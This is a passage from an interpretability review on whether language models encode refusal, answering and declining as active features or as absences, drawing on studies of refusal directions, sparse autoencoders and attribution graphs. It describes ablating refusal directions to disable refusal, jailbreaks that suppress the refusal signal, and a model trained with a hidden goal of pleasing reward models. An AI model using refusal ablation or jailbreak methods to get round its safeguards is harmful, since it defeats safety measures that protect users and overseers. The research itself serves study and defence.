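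Researchers often label a neuron by the inputs that give it its highest values. Anyone who labelled Kong and colleagues' neurons this way would have taken the negative side for the unmarked one and missed that the model relies on it. The study concerns grammar, so it doesn't show whether refusal or honesty also depends on negative values.

### Three tests

Three tests can together narrow down how a model encodes a default. In a neutral-input test, researchers measure which side of the contrast neutral inputs resemble. In an active-feature test, they look for features that are on during the default behaviour and off during the marked one. In a removal test, they remove those features and check whether the default behaviour breaks down.

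The neutral-input test is the easiest to run and also the easiest to misinterpret. A chat model given no instructions about how to behave answers as the Assistant by default. Its activations will therefore resemble those of a model told to act as the Assistant, whether that default consists of many features or none.

The small active default introduced earlier, the unit z = max(0, b − w·c), illustrates the problem. Let c be the refusal signal, with b = 1 and w = 2.

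| Input | c | z |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 1 | 0 |
| Answered request | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral text | 0 | 1 |

Closeness to neutral inputs shows which behaviour is the default, but not whether a model represents it. Here, neutral text matches the answered request exactly, which makes refusal look marked and answering look like the absence of a feature, even though the model has a unit for answering, z. Deleting the column for z turns the active default into an absent one, and neutral text still matches the answered request exactly. The same caution applies to comparisons of truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, since a model that is truthful by default will also be truthful when the prompt is neutral.

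Neutral inputs are more informative if the default doesn't apply to them. For the Assistant, these could be passages from novels or web pages where no assistant is speaking. If z switches on only when someone makes a request, it will be 0 for such a passage, and the passage will differ from both refused and answered requests. But a novel also differs from a chat in vocabulary, format and much else. Using several unrelated kinds of neutral text helps, because a difference that appears with all of them is less likely to come from the peculiarities of any one.

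An active-feature test can fail for a related reason. When researchers compare two sets of chats by subtraction, a feature that is on in every chat has the same value in both sets and cancels out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such features in a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models (models that score replies during training). To the surprise of Lindsey and colleagues, the model's features for these biases were active in every dialogue between a human and the assistant, even where no bias was relevant. They received input directly from features that detect this dialogue format.

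This default has active features, and comparing relevant with irrelevant chats would probably have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues think that fine-tuning tied the biases to the Assistant character because this was the simplest mechanism available. They suggest looking for other features tied to the dialogue format to find a model's most ingrained traits. But researchers had trained this model to be unusual, so it is evidence that active defaults can occur, but not much evidence of how common they are in ordinary assistants.

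Searches also miss a lot. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that failing to find problems with it would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Failing to find features for answering would be similarly modest evidence that none exist.

The result of a removal test depends on the value that replaces the feature, which has to come from inputs on which the default is off. If a default feature is 1 on 98% of ordinary text inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.98, and replacing 1 with that average will change almost nothing.

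An intervention can also push a feature too far. In their inhibition experiments, Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original value. This is a good way to test whether a feature has any influence, but such negative values may never occur naturally, and the model could respond to them as the opposite of the feature instead of its absence. Testing a series of values would show whether the default breaks down within the range found in marked examples or only well beyond it.

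Any large enough intervention will stop a model from answering questions properly, so a removal test also needs a control like the one in the grammar experiment. Researchers could remove other features until the model predicts ordinary text as badly as it does without the candidate features. If the model still answers requests normally, but stops answering when the candidates are removed, the candidates do something specific to the default. A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret, because several features may support the same default and the others could compensate for the loss of one.

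### Asymmetries that come from the tools

Sparse autoencoders can make a contrast look more or less lopsided than it is, partly because latents in standard ones can't take negative values. *AbsTopK* proposes an alternative that allows negative values, and demonstrates it on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain "man" or "woman". One latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

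The paper compares this design with two standard kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, using two layers of each. The signed SAEs generally reconstructed activations more accurately. On six tasks that measure how well latents isolate concepts, they had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied for best in one. They did best in every setting on the two tasks that ablate latents to change what a classifier can detect. They did worse in a few cases, such as on one layer of Pythia, where classifiers trained on a few signed latents were less accurate than those trained on standard ones.

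Steering with signed latents at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3. The standard SAEs reached 79.1 and 78.2, and a difference in means reached 80.6. The signed latents beat the standard ones on safety in all four settings tested, but the difference in means beat the signed latents in three. The signed latents preserved scores on a test of general knowledge at least as well as the difference in means did.

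These results support the view that standard SAEs lose something by excluding negative values, but they don't show that any particular contrast has two meaningful ends inside the model. A signed SAE can make a one-sided contrast look two-ended, because it measures everything relative to the constant it adds to each reconstruction. In the example with A at 5 and B at 2, a constant of 3.5 gives A a latent value of 1.5 and B −1.5, even if neutral inputs are at 2.2 and only A is marked. The pairs with "man" and "woman" have the same limitation, since they don't show where a neutral word such as "person" would fall.

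When a standard SAE has separate latents for two opposite behaviours, the angle between them helps to show whether they are halves of one axis. Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of two latents' input directions by that of their output directions. A pair of exact opposites scores (−1) × (−1) = 1, and two unrelated latents score about 0. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already found such pairs among the most frequently active latents in GPT-2 small, and conjectured that training had failed to find the best solution, leaving one latent to cancel the other's errors. But Dorrell's analysis predicts such pairs in an ideal SAE when neither end of the axis has a majority of the data.

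The two ends of such a line need not have fixed meanings. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B that seem to track whatever a text is currently about. In one document, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering towards one latent tended to shift the model's continuation towards the topic it had tracked in that document. But when a judge compared the continuations with examples of the latent from other documents, it found most cases unclear. It makes no sense to ask which end of such a direction is marked across all texts.

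The constant in an SAE is especially troublesome for defaults because it can absorb part of a feature that is always on. Dorrell shows that an optimal latent must be off at least some of the time, because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by moving part of the latent into the constant. Suppose a default feature is 3 on most inputs and between 3 and 5 on the others. When the penalty is small, the best SAE puts 3 into the constant and uses a single latent that varies between 0 and 2. The latent is then 0 on inputs where the feature is 3, so a researcher who sets the latent to 0 to remove the default will leave most of the default in place. Sun and colleagues ablated some of their frequent latents in a similar way, by setting the corresponding direction to its value in the SAE's constant. That suited their aim of seeing how variation along the direction affects the model's confidence,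 but it would be the wrong way to switch off a default.

Whether a default ends up in the constant depends on the text used to train the SAE. Dorrell took an SAE trained on GPT-2 small's activations for mostly English web pages and applied it to other kinds of text. One latent that had responded to occasional foreign words in English sentences, such as "résumé", was active across much of French Wikipedia. An SAE trained only on French text could have represented that property in its constant instead of a latent. Similarly, an SAE trained on web pages might have a latent for assistant-like replies that stays active throughout a conversation, while one trained only on conversations might have no such latent. A search for the Assistant's default features should therefore use an SAE trained on a mixture of assistant replies and other text.

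Attribution graphs have a different limitation, which is that they omit inactive features. To make one, Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of the network with a dictionary of 30 million features, then trace which active features influenced each other and the output on a given prompt. Suppose a model has features for answering that are active by default, and it refuses a request by suppressing them. The graph would omit both those features and their suppression. It would show signs of harm leading to refusal, exactly as it would if answering had no features. Researchers can recover some of what is missing by comparing pairs of prompts and adding features that are active in only one of the two, which is how they found the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

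When a model answers a request, features for answering would be active and could appear in the graph, but researchers might still pay them little attention. Lindsey and colleagues describe many active features as "boring", such as those in arithmetic prompts that represent only that the text involves numbers. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it chose its answer, so researchers tend to pass over them. A feature that represents only that an assistant is answering a question would look much the same.

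## Is refusing a harmful request a signal added to compliance?

Researchers have found internal signals that make chat models refuse harmful requests, so refusal is marked in at least some models. They have looked much less for signals that make a model answer. This makes it hard to tell from most of the evidence whether compliance is only the absence of a refusal signal or has a signal of its own.

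### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts in a range of open chat models. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) summarises this work as showing that each model has a single direction that disables refusal when removed and causes it when added. The paper describes refusal in three stages. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and the later layers produce a refusal if that signal is strong.

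Researchers could control refusal in both directions even if answering had its own feature. So although this control suggests a one-sided contrast, in which refusal is a signal added to a model that otherwise answers, it doesn't establish one. In the table below, the first number is the strength of a refusal feature and the second is the strength of an answering feature.

| | One-sided contrast | Two-sided contrast |
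|---|---|---|
| Refused request | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Answered request | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Answered request plus the difference | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Refused request minus the difference | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Refused request after ablation | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Adding or subtracting the difference turns one kind of request into the other in both columns. Only ablation gives a different kind of result in each column, because in the two-sided case it leaves half of each feature. The model might still answer in that case if half of the refusal feature is too little to cause a refusal.

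Arditi and colleagues found that most harmless prompts have a component close to zero along the refusal direction, while harmful prompts have a large positive one. They give this as one reason ablation works better than subtraction, because ablation moves every harmful prompt to the usual value for harmless ones. In the two-sided column, an answered request would instead have a component of about −0.7. The measurement therefore favours a one-sided contrast if zero means "no refusal", but Marshall and colleagues showed that this assumption is not safe in every model. The measurement also does not rule out an active default, because a feature that prepares an answer to any request, harmful or not, would cancel out of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

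Refusal may also have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that several kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions. Steering along any of them still has much the same effect of making the model refuse more, including on benign prompts. Several marked features could therefore act through a single mechanism that controls refusal.

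### From particular harms to a refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi studied what raises the refusal signal in Gemma 2 2B. They calculated how a small change in the activations at layer 5 would change the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, then looked for SAE latents that pointed the same way. They used three prompts that the model answered but seemed close to refusing: how to hug someone, how to test the effect of a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service.

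The latents that would raise the signal most included ones for sexual content, infectious disease and scams. Adding one of these latents made the model refuse, and its refusals matched the latent's topic. With the "scam" latent, for example, it treated the question about payment as a request for help with fraud.

For the hugging prompt, Lee and colleagues also list the latents that would lower the signal most, including those for social gestures, farewells and greetings. Friendly content may therefore reduce refusal, not just fail to increase it. This hints that harmlessness has features too, but the researchers reported no steering with these latents. A latent for greetings also represents a topic, so it is not a feature for answering requests in general.

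Lindsey and colleagues found a similar path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's production model. In one prompt, they asked for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with two household products together. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone, but refuses this one because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced which features led to that word. They then estimated the connection strengths between features across many texts to see how features for harm are connected more generally.

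The connections suggest two groups of features. The first represents particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and is active mostly in ordinary text of the kind used for pretraining. It feeds the second group, which responds to many kinds of harmful request and is active mostly in conversations between a human and an assistant. The second group feeds refusal features deeper in the network. In the graph for one plainly dangerous request, features for dialogue and for requests also contributed. A news story about hacking would therefore probably activate the first group without causing anything like a refusal.

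On 200 harmful prompts from a public test set, several dozen features consistently influenced Haiku's refusals. The features' outputs fell into several loose clusters. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

Every step in this circuit adds a signal, as one would expect if refusal is the marked behaviour. But the graphs would omit any features for answering that Haiku suppressed. The researchers also tested the circuit by removing features that promote refusal, which does not test which behaviour is the default.

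In another of their examples, Haiku began a harmful answer to a disguised request, then broke off at the next sentence and refused. In the graphs for the first few words of the answer, most of the influence came from copying, grammar and the completion of familiar patterns. This is what we would expect if compliance were the default and had no feature of its own, but the evidence is thin. It covers a few words of one reply, and the graphs don't explain why the refusal features stayed inactive. The pattern also doesn't extend to every kind of refusal, since Haiku's features for declining when it lacks knowledge are on by default in chats.

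### Refusals before chat training

Lindsey and colleagues also noticed that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that chat fine-tuning then adds the refusal signal by connecting these to general features for harmful requests, which make the model refuse.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) offers similar evidence. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once, here a model before and after chat training. The latents specific to the chat model included some that activate on requests for harmful instructions, one that activates on sensitive content in general, and one that activates after the model has refused.

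However, a dictionary can miss a signal that the model has. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) studies a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, which has a refusal direction. SAEs trained on the model's activations on web text could not reconstruct that direction from a few interpretable latents. The shortage of refusal features in Lindsey and colleagues' dictionaries could therefore come partly from the text used to train them, and it is weak evidence about what Haiku had learned before fine-tuning.

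Experiments on base models, which have had no chat training, give more direct evidence. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The count relied on stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed refusals that were worded differently.

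In Qwen and Gemma, the refusal direction from the chat model also affected refusals in the base model. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. Chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal signal that the base models already had.

These base models' pretraining data may have included chatbot refusals, since the models were released after ChatGPT. Readers of the post also pointed out that developers of such models filter their data and sometimes add synthetic text or instruction-following examples. LLaMA 1 is a cleaner case because its web data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and ablating the refusal direction did not stop them. Directions taken from the base model often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model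 responds that it does not understand or cannot help. Chat training seems to have changed the mechanism much more in LLaMA 1 than in the other models, similar to what Du and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

A comment under the post reports a result for Pythia 12B, a model with public training data that was not trained to be an assistant. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, though often incompetently.

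Developers can also deliberately introduce the refusal signal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. So where a model gets its refusal signal depends as much on its developer's choices as on the stage of training.

A base model that doesn't refuse a request does not necessarily answer it. When prompted in its chat model's format, the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, and LLaMA 1 sometimes repeated the instruction too. Reliable answering comes partly from later training, which could have created features for answering as well.

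### Judging harm and refusing are separate

So far "refusal" has meant both recognising that a request is harmful and declining to answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent these differently. They took activations from chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the symbols that the chat format adds to mark the end of the user's turn.

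The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activation for an answered harmful request tended to be closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, it tended to be closer to those for other answered requests. Similarly, activations for refused harmless requests tended to be closer to those for other harmless requests at first, and then to those for other refused requests. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness before it represents its own response.

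Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are nearly at right angles. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things.

The researchers therefore devised a task in which a refusing word means that a request is safe. They described what a user wanted and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these typical outcomes:

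| What the user wants | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something harmless | No | Certainly (steered towards harm) | No |
| Something harmful | Certainly | No (steered away from harm) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed the verdict. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" in both rows, even though "No" here means that the request is harmless. A stronger harm signal would have had the opposite effect, so the refusal direction seems to promote refusing words largely regardless of their meaning in context. However, this push towards "No" could hide a small change in the verdict.

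A model may encode "harmless" as the absence of a harm signal, and it may encode answering as the absence of a refusal signal. Neither claim implies the other, so they have to be examined separately.

| | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | High | High |
| Harmful request, answered | High | Low |
| Harmless request, refused | Low | High |
| Harmless request, answered | Low | Low |

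Only the last row could lack both the mark for harm and the mark for refusal. When a model answers a harmful request, its activations can still carry the mark for harm, and they would then differ from those for an ordinary answer.

Several results suggest that the second row is common. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also barely changed their representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal, and it correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, classified 17.8% correctly. Some attacks may still weaken the harm signal, though. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks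 suppress both before the model starts its reply. It proposes a form of fine-tuning that ties the two together.

It is unclear whether "harmless" has its own feature. Zhao and colleagues assign each request to the nearer of two clusters, one harmful and one harmless, so their method treats both clusters alike. Steering away from harm could have removed a feature for harm or added one for harmlessness. Testing text that makes no request would help distinguish these possibilities.

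### Commands, questions and an apparent asymmetry

If refusal is a response to harm, changing the grammar of a request shouldn't affect it. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested this by rewriting 100 harmful commands in seven other forms, including questions and statements, while keeping the meaning. They gave each of 16 models ten attempts at every prompt. Depending on the model, the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the model's most vulnerable form than for commands. In the models they probed, changing the grammar often stopped the refusal, but probes trained only on commands still detected harm about equally well in every form, with an accuracy of around 70%.

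To find the cause, the researchers searched Gemma 2 2B for latents that would raise the refusal signal and were more active for commands. They focused on a latent in layer 5 that seems to represent imperative verbs. They then strengthened it on requests that the model had answered and that weren't phrased as commands, and weakened it on commands that the model had refused.

| Prompts | Change to the latent | Result |
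|---|---|---|
| 97 answered harmful prompts that were not commands | Strengthened | 100% became refusals |
| The same kind of prompts, with three random latents instead | Strengthened | 18% became refusals, on average |
| Answered benign prompts that resemble harmful ones | Strengthened | 49% to 66% became refusals, depending on the form |
| 100 refused harmful commands | Weakened | 8% drew a harmful answer and 23% a harmless one |

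The 97 prompts came from seven forms, with 2 to 24 in each. Klerings and colleagues report a random-latent baseline for causing refusals but not for suppressing them. They found a similar asymmetry with related latents in two larger models. Strengthening the latent caused refusals in 97% of cases in Qwen 2.5 7B and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B, while weakening it led to compliance in 23% and 3%, respectively.

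The comparison behind the 100% and 8% figures is uneven, so the gap may not show that refusal is marked and answering is not. The researchers caused refusals using the strength that raised the refusal signal furthest. They suppressed refusals using the weakest setting that brought the signal below its average for answered prompts, because stronger settings can derail the model's reply. The prompts also differed. The answered ones were harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse, so many were probably already close to the refusal threshold.

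A simple sum gives the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses when a request's harm value, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the request is a command, reaches 1. It answers a harmful question with a harm value of 0.8, but adding the bonus raises the total to 1.1 and the model refuses. A harmful command with a harm value of 1.3 totals 1.6, and the model still refuses it without the bonus because 1.3 is above the threshold. An everyday command has a harm value near 0, so the bonus makes no difference. Consistent with this, Klerings and colleagues found that three other models almost never refused everyday commands.

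None of this depends on whether answering has a feature. The sum also fits the results better than Klerings and colleagues' conclusion that the command form is necessary for refusal. Without steering, Gemma gave harmful answers to at most 24 of the 100 harmful prompts in each of the other forms, so refusal can't require a command.

The suppression result is more surprising if refusal depends on a single direction. The researchers weakened the latent enough to bring the refusal signal down to the level of answered prompts, yet the model still refused most of the time. Some of what causes refusal must therefore be in directions or at tokens that this measurement doesn't cover.

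Klerings and colleagues traced the role of grammar to training data. In the post-training datasets they examined, 59% to 87% of the prompts were commands. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in three ways and again counted how many harmful prompts got a harmful answer within ten attempts.

| Safety examples in training | Commands | Most vulnerable form in the commands-only model |
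|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| Varied forms | 23% | 8% |

Even without safety examples, the model gave no harmful answer to 62% of the commands, consistent with the finding that base models already refuse to some extent. Safety examples phrased as commands eliminated harmful answers to commands but hardly affected the most vulnerable form. The model trained on them had learned to refuse a fairly narrow set of requests, and it answered much of the rest, including harmful requests. Answering was in this way much like the ergative in Mam.

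## Is declining to answer the default when the model lacks knowledge?

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline factual questions in a chat by default and to answer only when it recognises what the question is about. It handles harmful requests the opposite way, refusing only when there is an added signal. Haiku also has features for declining, and these are active by default. Some smaller models seem to attempt an answer by default.

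### The "can't answer" circuit

Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku on Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. Without the chat format, and given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards such guesses because a sport usually follows those words. When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

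In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a question or explains that it lacks information. The chat format alone seems to switch them on, because they get direct input from features that are active in human-assistant conversations generally. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since the pieces of the name and a general feature for first names activate them.

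When the question is about Michael Jordan instead, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activate more general features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Each "can't answer" feature was either inactive or weaker than it was for Batkin.

The unit z = max(0, b − w·c) is a simple model of this circuit. Here z is the "can't answer" signal, b is the input from the chat format, and c is the signal that the model recognises the name. The values below are illustrative, with w = 2.

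| Prompt | b | c | z | Haiku's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, no chat format | 0 | 0 | 0 | Guesses a sport |
| Batkin, in a chat | 1 | 0 | 1 | Declines |
| Jordan, in a chat | 1 | 1 | 0 | Answers |

Declining is the default only within a chat. A weather report with no chat format would also have z = 0, like the question about Jordan. A researcher who used the report as the neutral input would therefore wrongly conclude that answering is the default and declining is marked.

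When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features weakened and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. It still gave the right kind of answer, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. When they weakened the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is better evidence that declining is the default, because the researchers weakened a sign of knowledge without adding a sign of ignorance.

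The circuit may also explain some hallucinations. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined when they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, while none of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Substantially inhibiting the known-entity and known-answer features in the Karpathy prompt strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made Haiku decline. Recognition of Karpathy's name was apparently enough to inhibit Haiku's default of declining, even though it lacked the answer.

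The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. They were also surprised that activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. This may be only weak evidence against the circuit, because in the simple model, raising b from 1 to 1.5 leaves z at 0 as long as Haiku still recognises Jordan.

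It is less clear how far the default extends. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's public summary of the study, describes declining to speculate as Claude's default whenever someone asks it a question. But the published examples are about people, and Haiku's ability to write a poem on request can't depend on recognising a name. In such cases, either something else inhibits the "can't answer" features or they are too weak to matter.

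Even so, a default cautious behaviour can be encoded by active features rather than by the absence of a feature, as in Haiku. Researchers could therefore monitor or strengthen Haiku's "can't answer" features directly.

### Latents for known and unknown names

A few months before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported related features in Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked the base model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for SAE latents that, for all four types of entity, were active on the last token of the name much more often in one group than in the other.

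The search found a latent for known entities, which is active on "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and a latent for unknown entities, which is active on "Turquoise Submarine", "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

These latents came from SAEs trained on the base model, but they also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction made the model decline almost every time, and removing that direction from its weights made it decline much less often. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline only slightly less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing signal for unfamiliarity, much as it seems to reuse existing representations of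 harm.

The unknown-entity latent also affects how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are parts of the network that copy information from earlier tokens, and some of them normally extract facts from an entity's name. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the latent, these heads paid less attention to the name, even for known entities.

Familiar and unfamiliar names each have their own latent, which suggests that both sides of the contrast are marked when the model processes a name. Text without names would usually activate neither latent. However, Ferrando and colleagues excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, so their search could not have found a default that is active in most text. The two latents could also be halves of a single axis.

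Unfamiliarity could still be a default among names, as it seems to be in Haiku. The model can hardly have learned in advance that "Michael Joordan" is unfamiliar, so the unknown-entity latent probably responds to any name that the rest of the network has not recognised. The latent would then work like z, with b representing the presence of a name. The contrast would look two-sided across all text but would have an active default among names.

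### What the latents do at their normal strength

Ferrando and colleagues added a direction about twice as long as the activation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same latents in Gemma 2 2B affect the model's answers at values that occur naturally. On 400 questions about unknown entities, they first confirmed that strong steering raised the share the model declined to answer, from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-entity latent near the top of its natural range on the last token of the name, the share changed by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it far above that range on the same token raised the share by 12 points.

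Che and Li also swapped the latents' values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each pairing a known entity with an unknown one. Without any intervention, the model declined 27.7 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. If a latent caused this gap, giving the known-entity question the latent's value from the unknown-entity question should make the model decline about as often as it does for the unknown entity.

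| Exchange of natural values | Share of the gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, from unknown to known | 12% |
| Unknown-entity latent, from known to unknown | 7% |
| Known-entity latent, from unknown to known | 5% |
| Known-entity latent, from known to unknown | 20% |

None of these effects was distinguishable from zero. In a separate check, editing a refusal direction at natural values changed behaviour by 29 points, so such edits can work. The two latents track familiarity, but there is little evidence that the model uses either to decide whether to answer.

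The model may instead represent familiarity along a direction that no single latent captures. Che and Li therefore repeated the exchange using the difference in means between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving known names to the unknown value reproduced 89% of the gap, but moving unknown names to the known value removed only 7%. In Gemma, moving known names reproduced 27% of the gap, and moving unknown names removed 61%.

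The exchanges show how much a model depends on one direction at one token, but they don't identify the default. Adding the unfamiliarity signal makes Llama decline, but removing it doesn't stop Llama from declining. This could mean that unfamiliarity is marked, but it would also happen if any one of several signals were enough to make Llama decline, because removing one would leave the others in place. Gemma would show the opposite pattern if it needed several signals together to decline.

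Models may even use mostly different directions to represent unfamiliarity and to act on it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates invented entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards but barely affects whether the model declines. Another direction controls declining but detects invented entities poorly. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and the gap was already present before instruction tuning. We therefore can't use a two-sided contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs to infer whether a model declines by default.

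### Models that answer by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) argues that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has the opposite default from Haiku. On 784 factual questions, it gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones, and declined 147 times. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model seems to decline when it detects a cue that the event is too recent, and otherwise to attempt an answer whether or not it knows one.

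Kazei then searched a dictionary of 32,768 SAE latents. One latent promotes the word "As", which typically begins the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). It was active for every refusal and for 49% of the wrong answers. No comparable latent marked the wrong answers, so Kazei concludes that attempting an answer is the default and declining is "the marked state".

The model also responded to steering in both directions. A push towards refusal of about 0.9 times the average activation size made 97% of wrong answers begin with refusal words. Only 30% ended as refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. A push in the opposite direction of about 1.2 times the average activation size turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. The direction seems to control how the reply begins and to have little effect on what the model knows.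 But as with harmful requests, control in both directions is compatible with a feature for answering.

Failing to find such a feature is also weak evidence that none exists. Kazei used one dictionary, trained on the base model, at one layer. The dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the activations. Some of the latents most associated with wrong answers were for the formatting of an attempted answer, and these might be features for answering.

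Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. The proposed cause is post-training, which for Llama 3 included a stage that taught models to decline questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. That is plausible, but a model could decline this often with either encoding. Kazei also counts Gemma 2 as declining by default, which fits less well with the other results. Gemma 2 2B declined only a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, and strengthening its known-entity latent had little effect.

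Evidence from more models also suggests that answering is a common default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on questions that were unanswerable or lacked necessary information. They compared the highest score a model gave to a first token for declining with the highest score it gave to any other first token, then traced the difference to individual attention heads and other components.

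On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Even when a model declined, the summed contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of its layers, and only later layers reversed this. Declining therefore looks like a late correction to a default of answering. Some of the early lean towards answering could come from the measure itself, because the best token for answering is chosen from almost the entire vocabulary, while the best token for declining is chosen from a short list.

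A removal experiment gives more direct evidence on whether declining is the default. Nguyen and colleagues identified components that push more strongly towards answering when a question is answerable. Weakening Haiku's known-answer features, which play a similar role, made it less willing to answer. Removing the corresponding components from the ten models instead changed decisions from declining to answering much more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), and the models became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. If the models declined by default, removing these components should have left them declining. However, whole components do many things, so removing them is a cruder test than weakening a few features.

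### Lack of knowledge and safety as reasons to refuse

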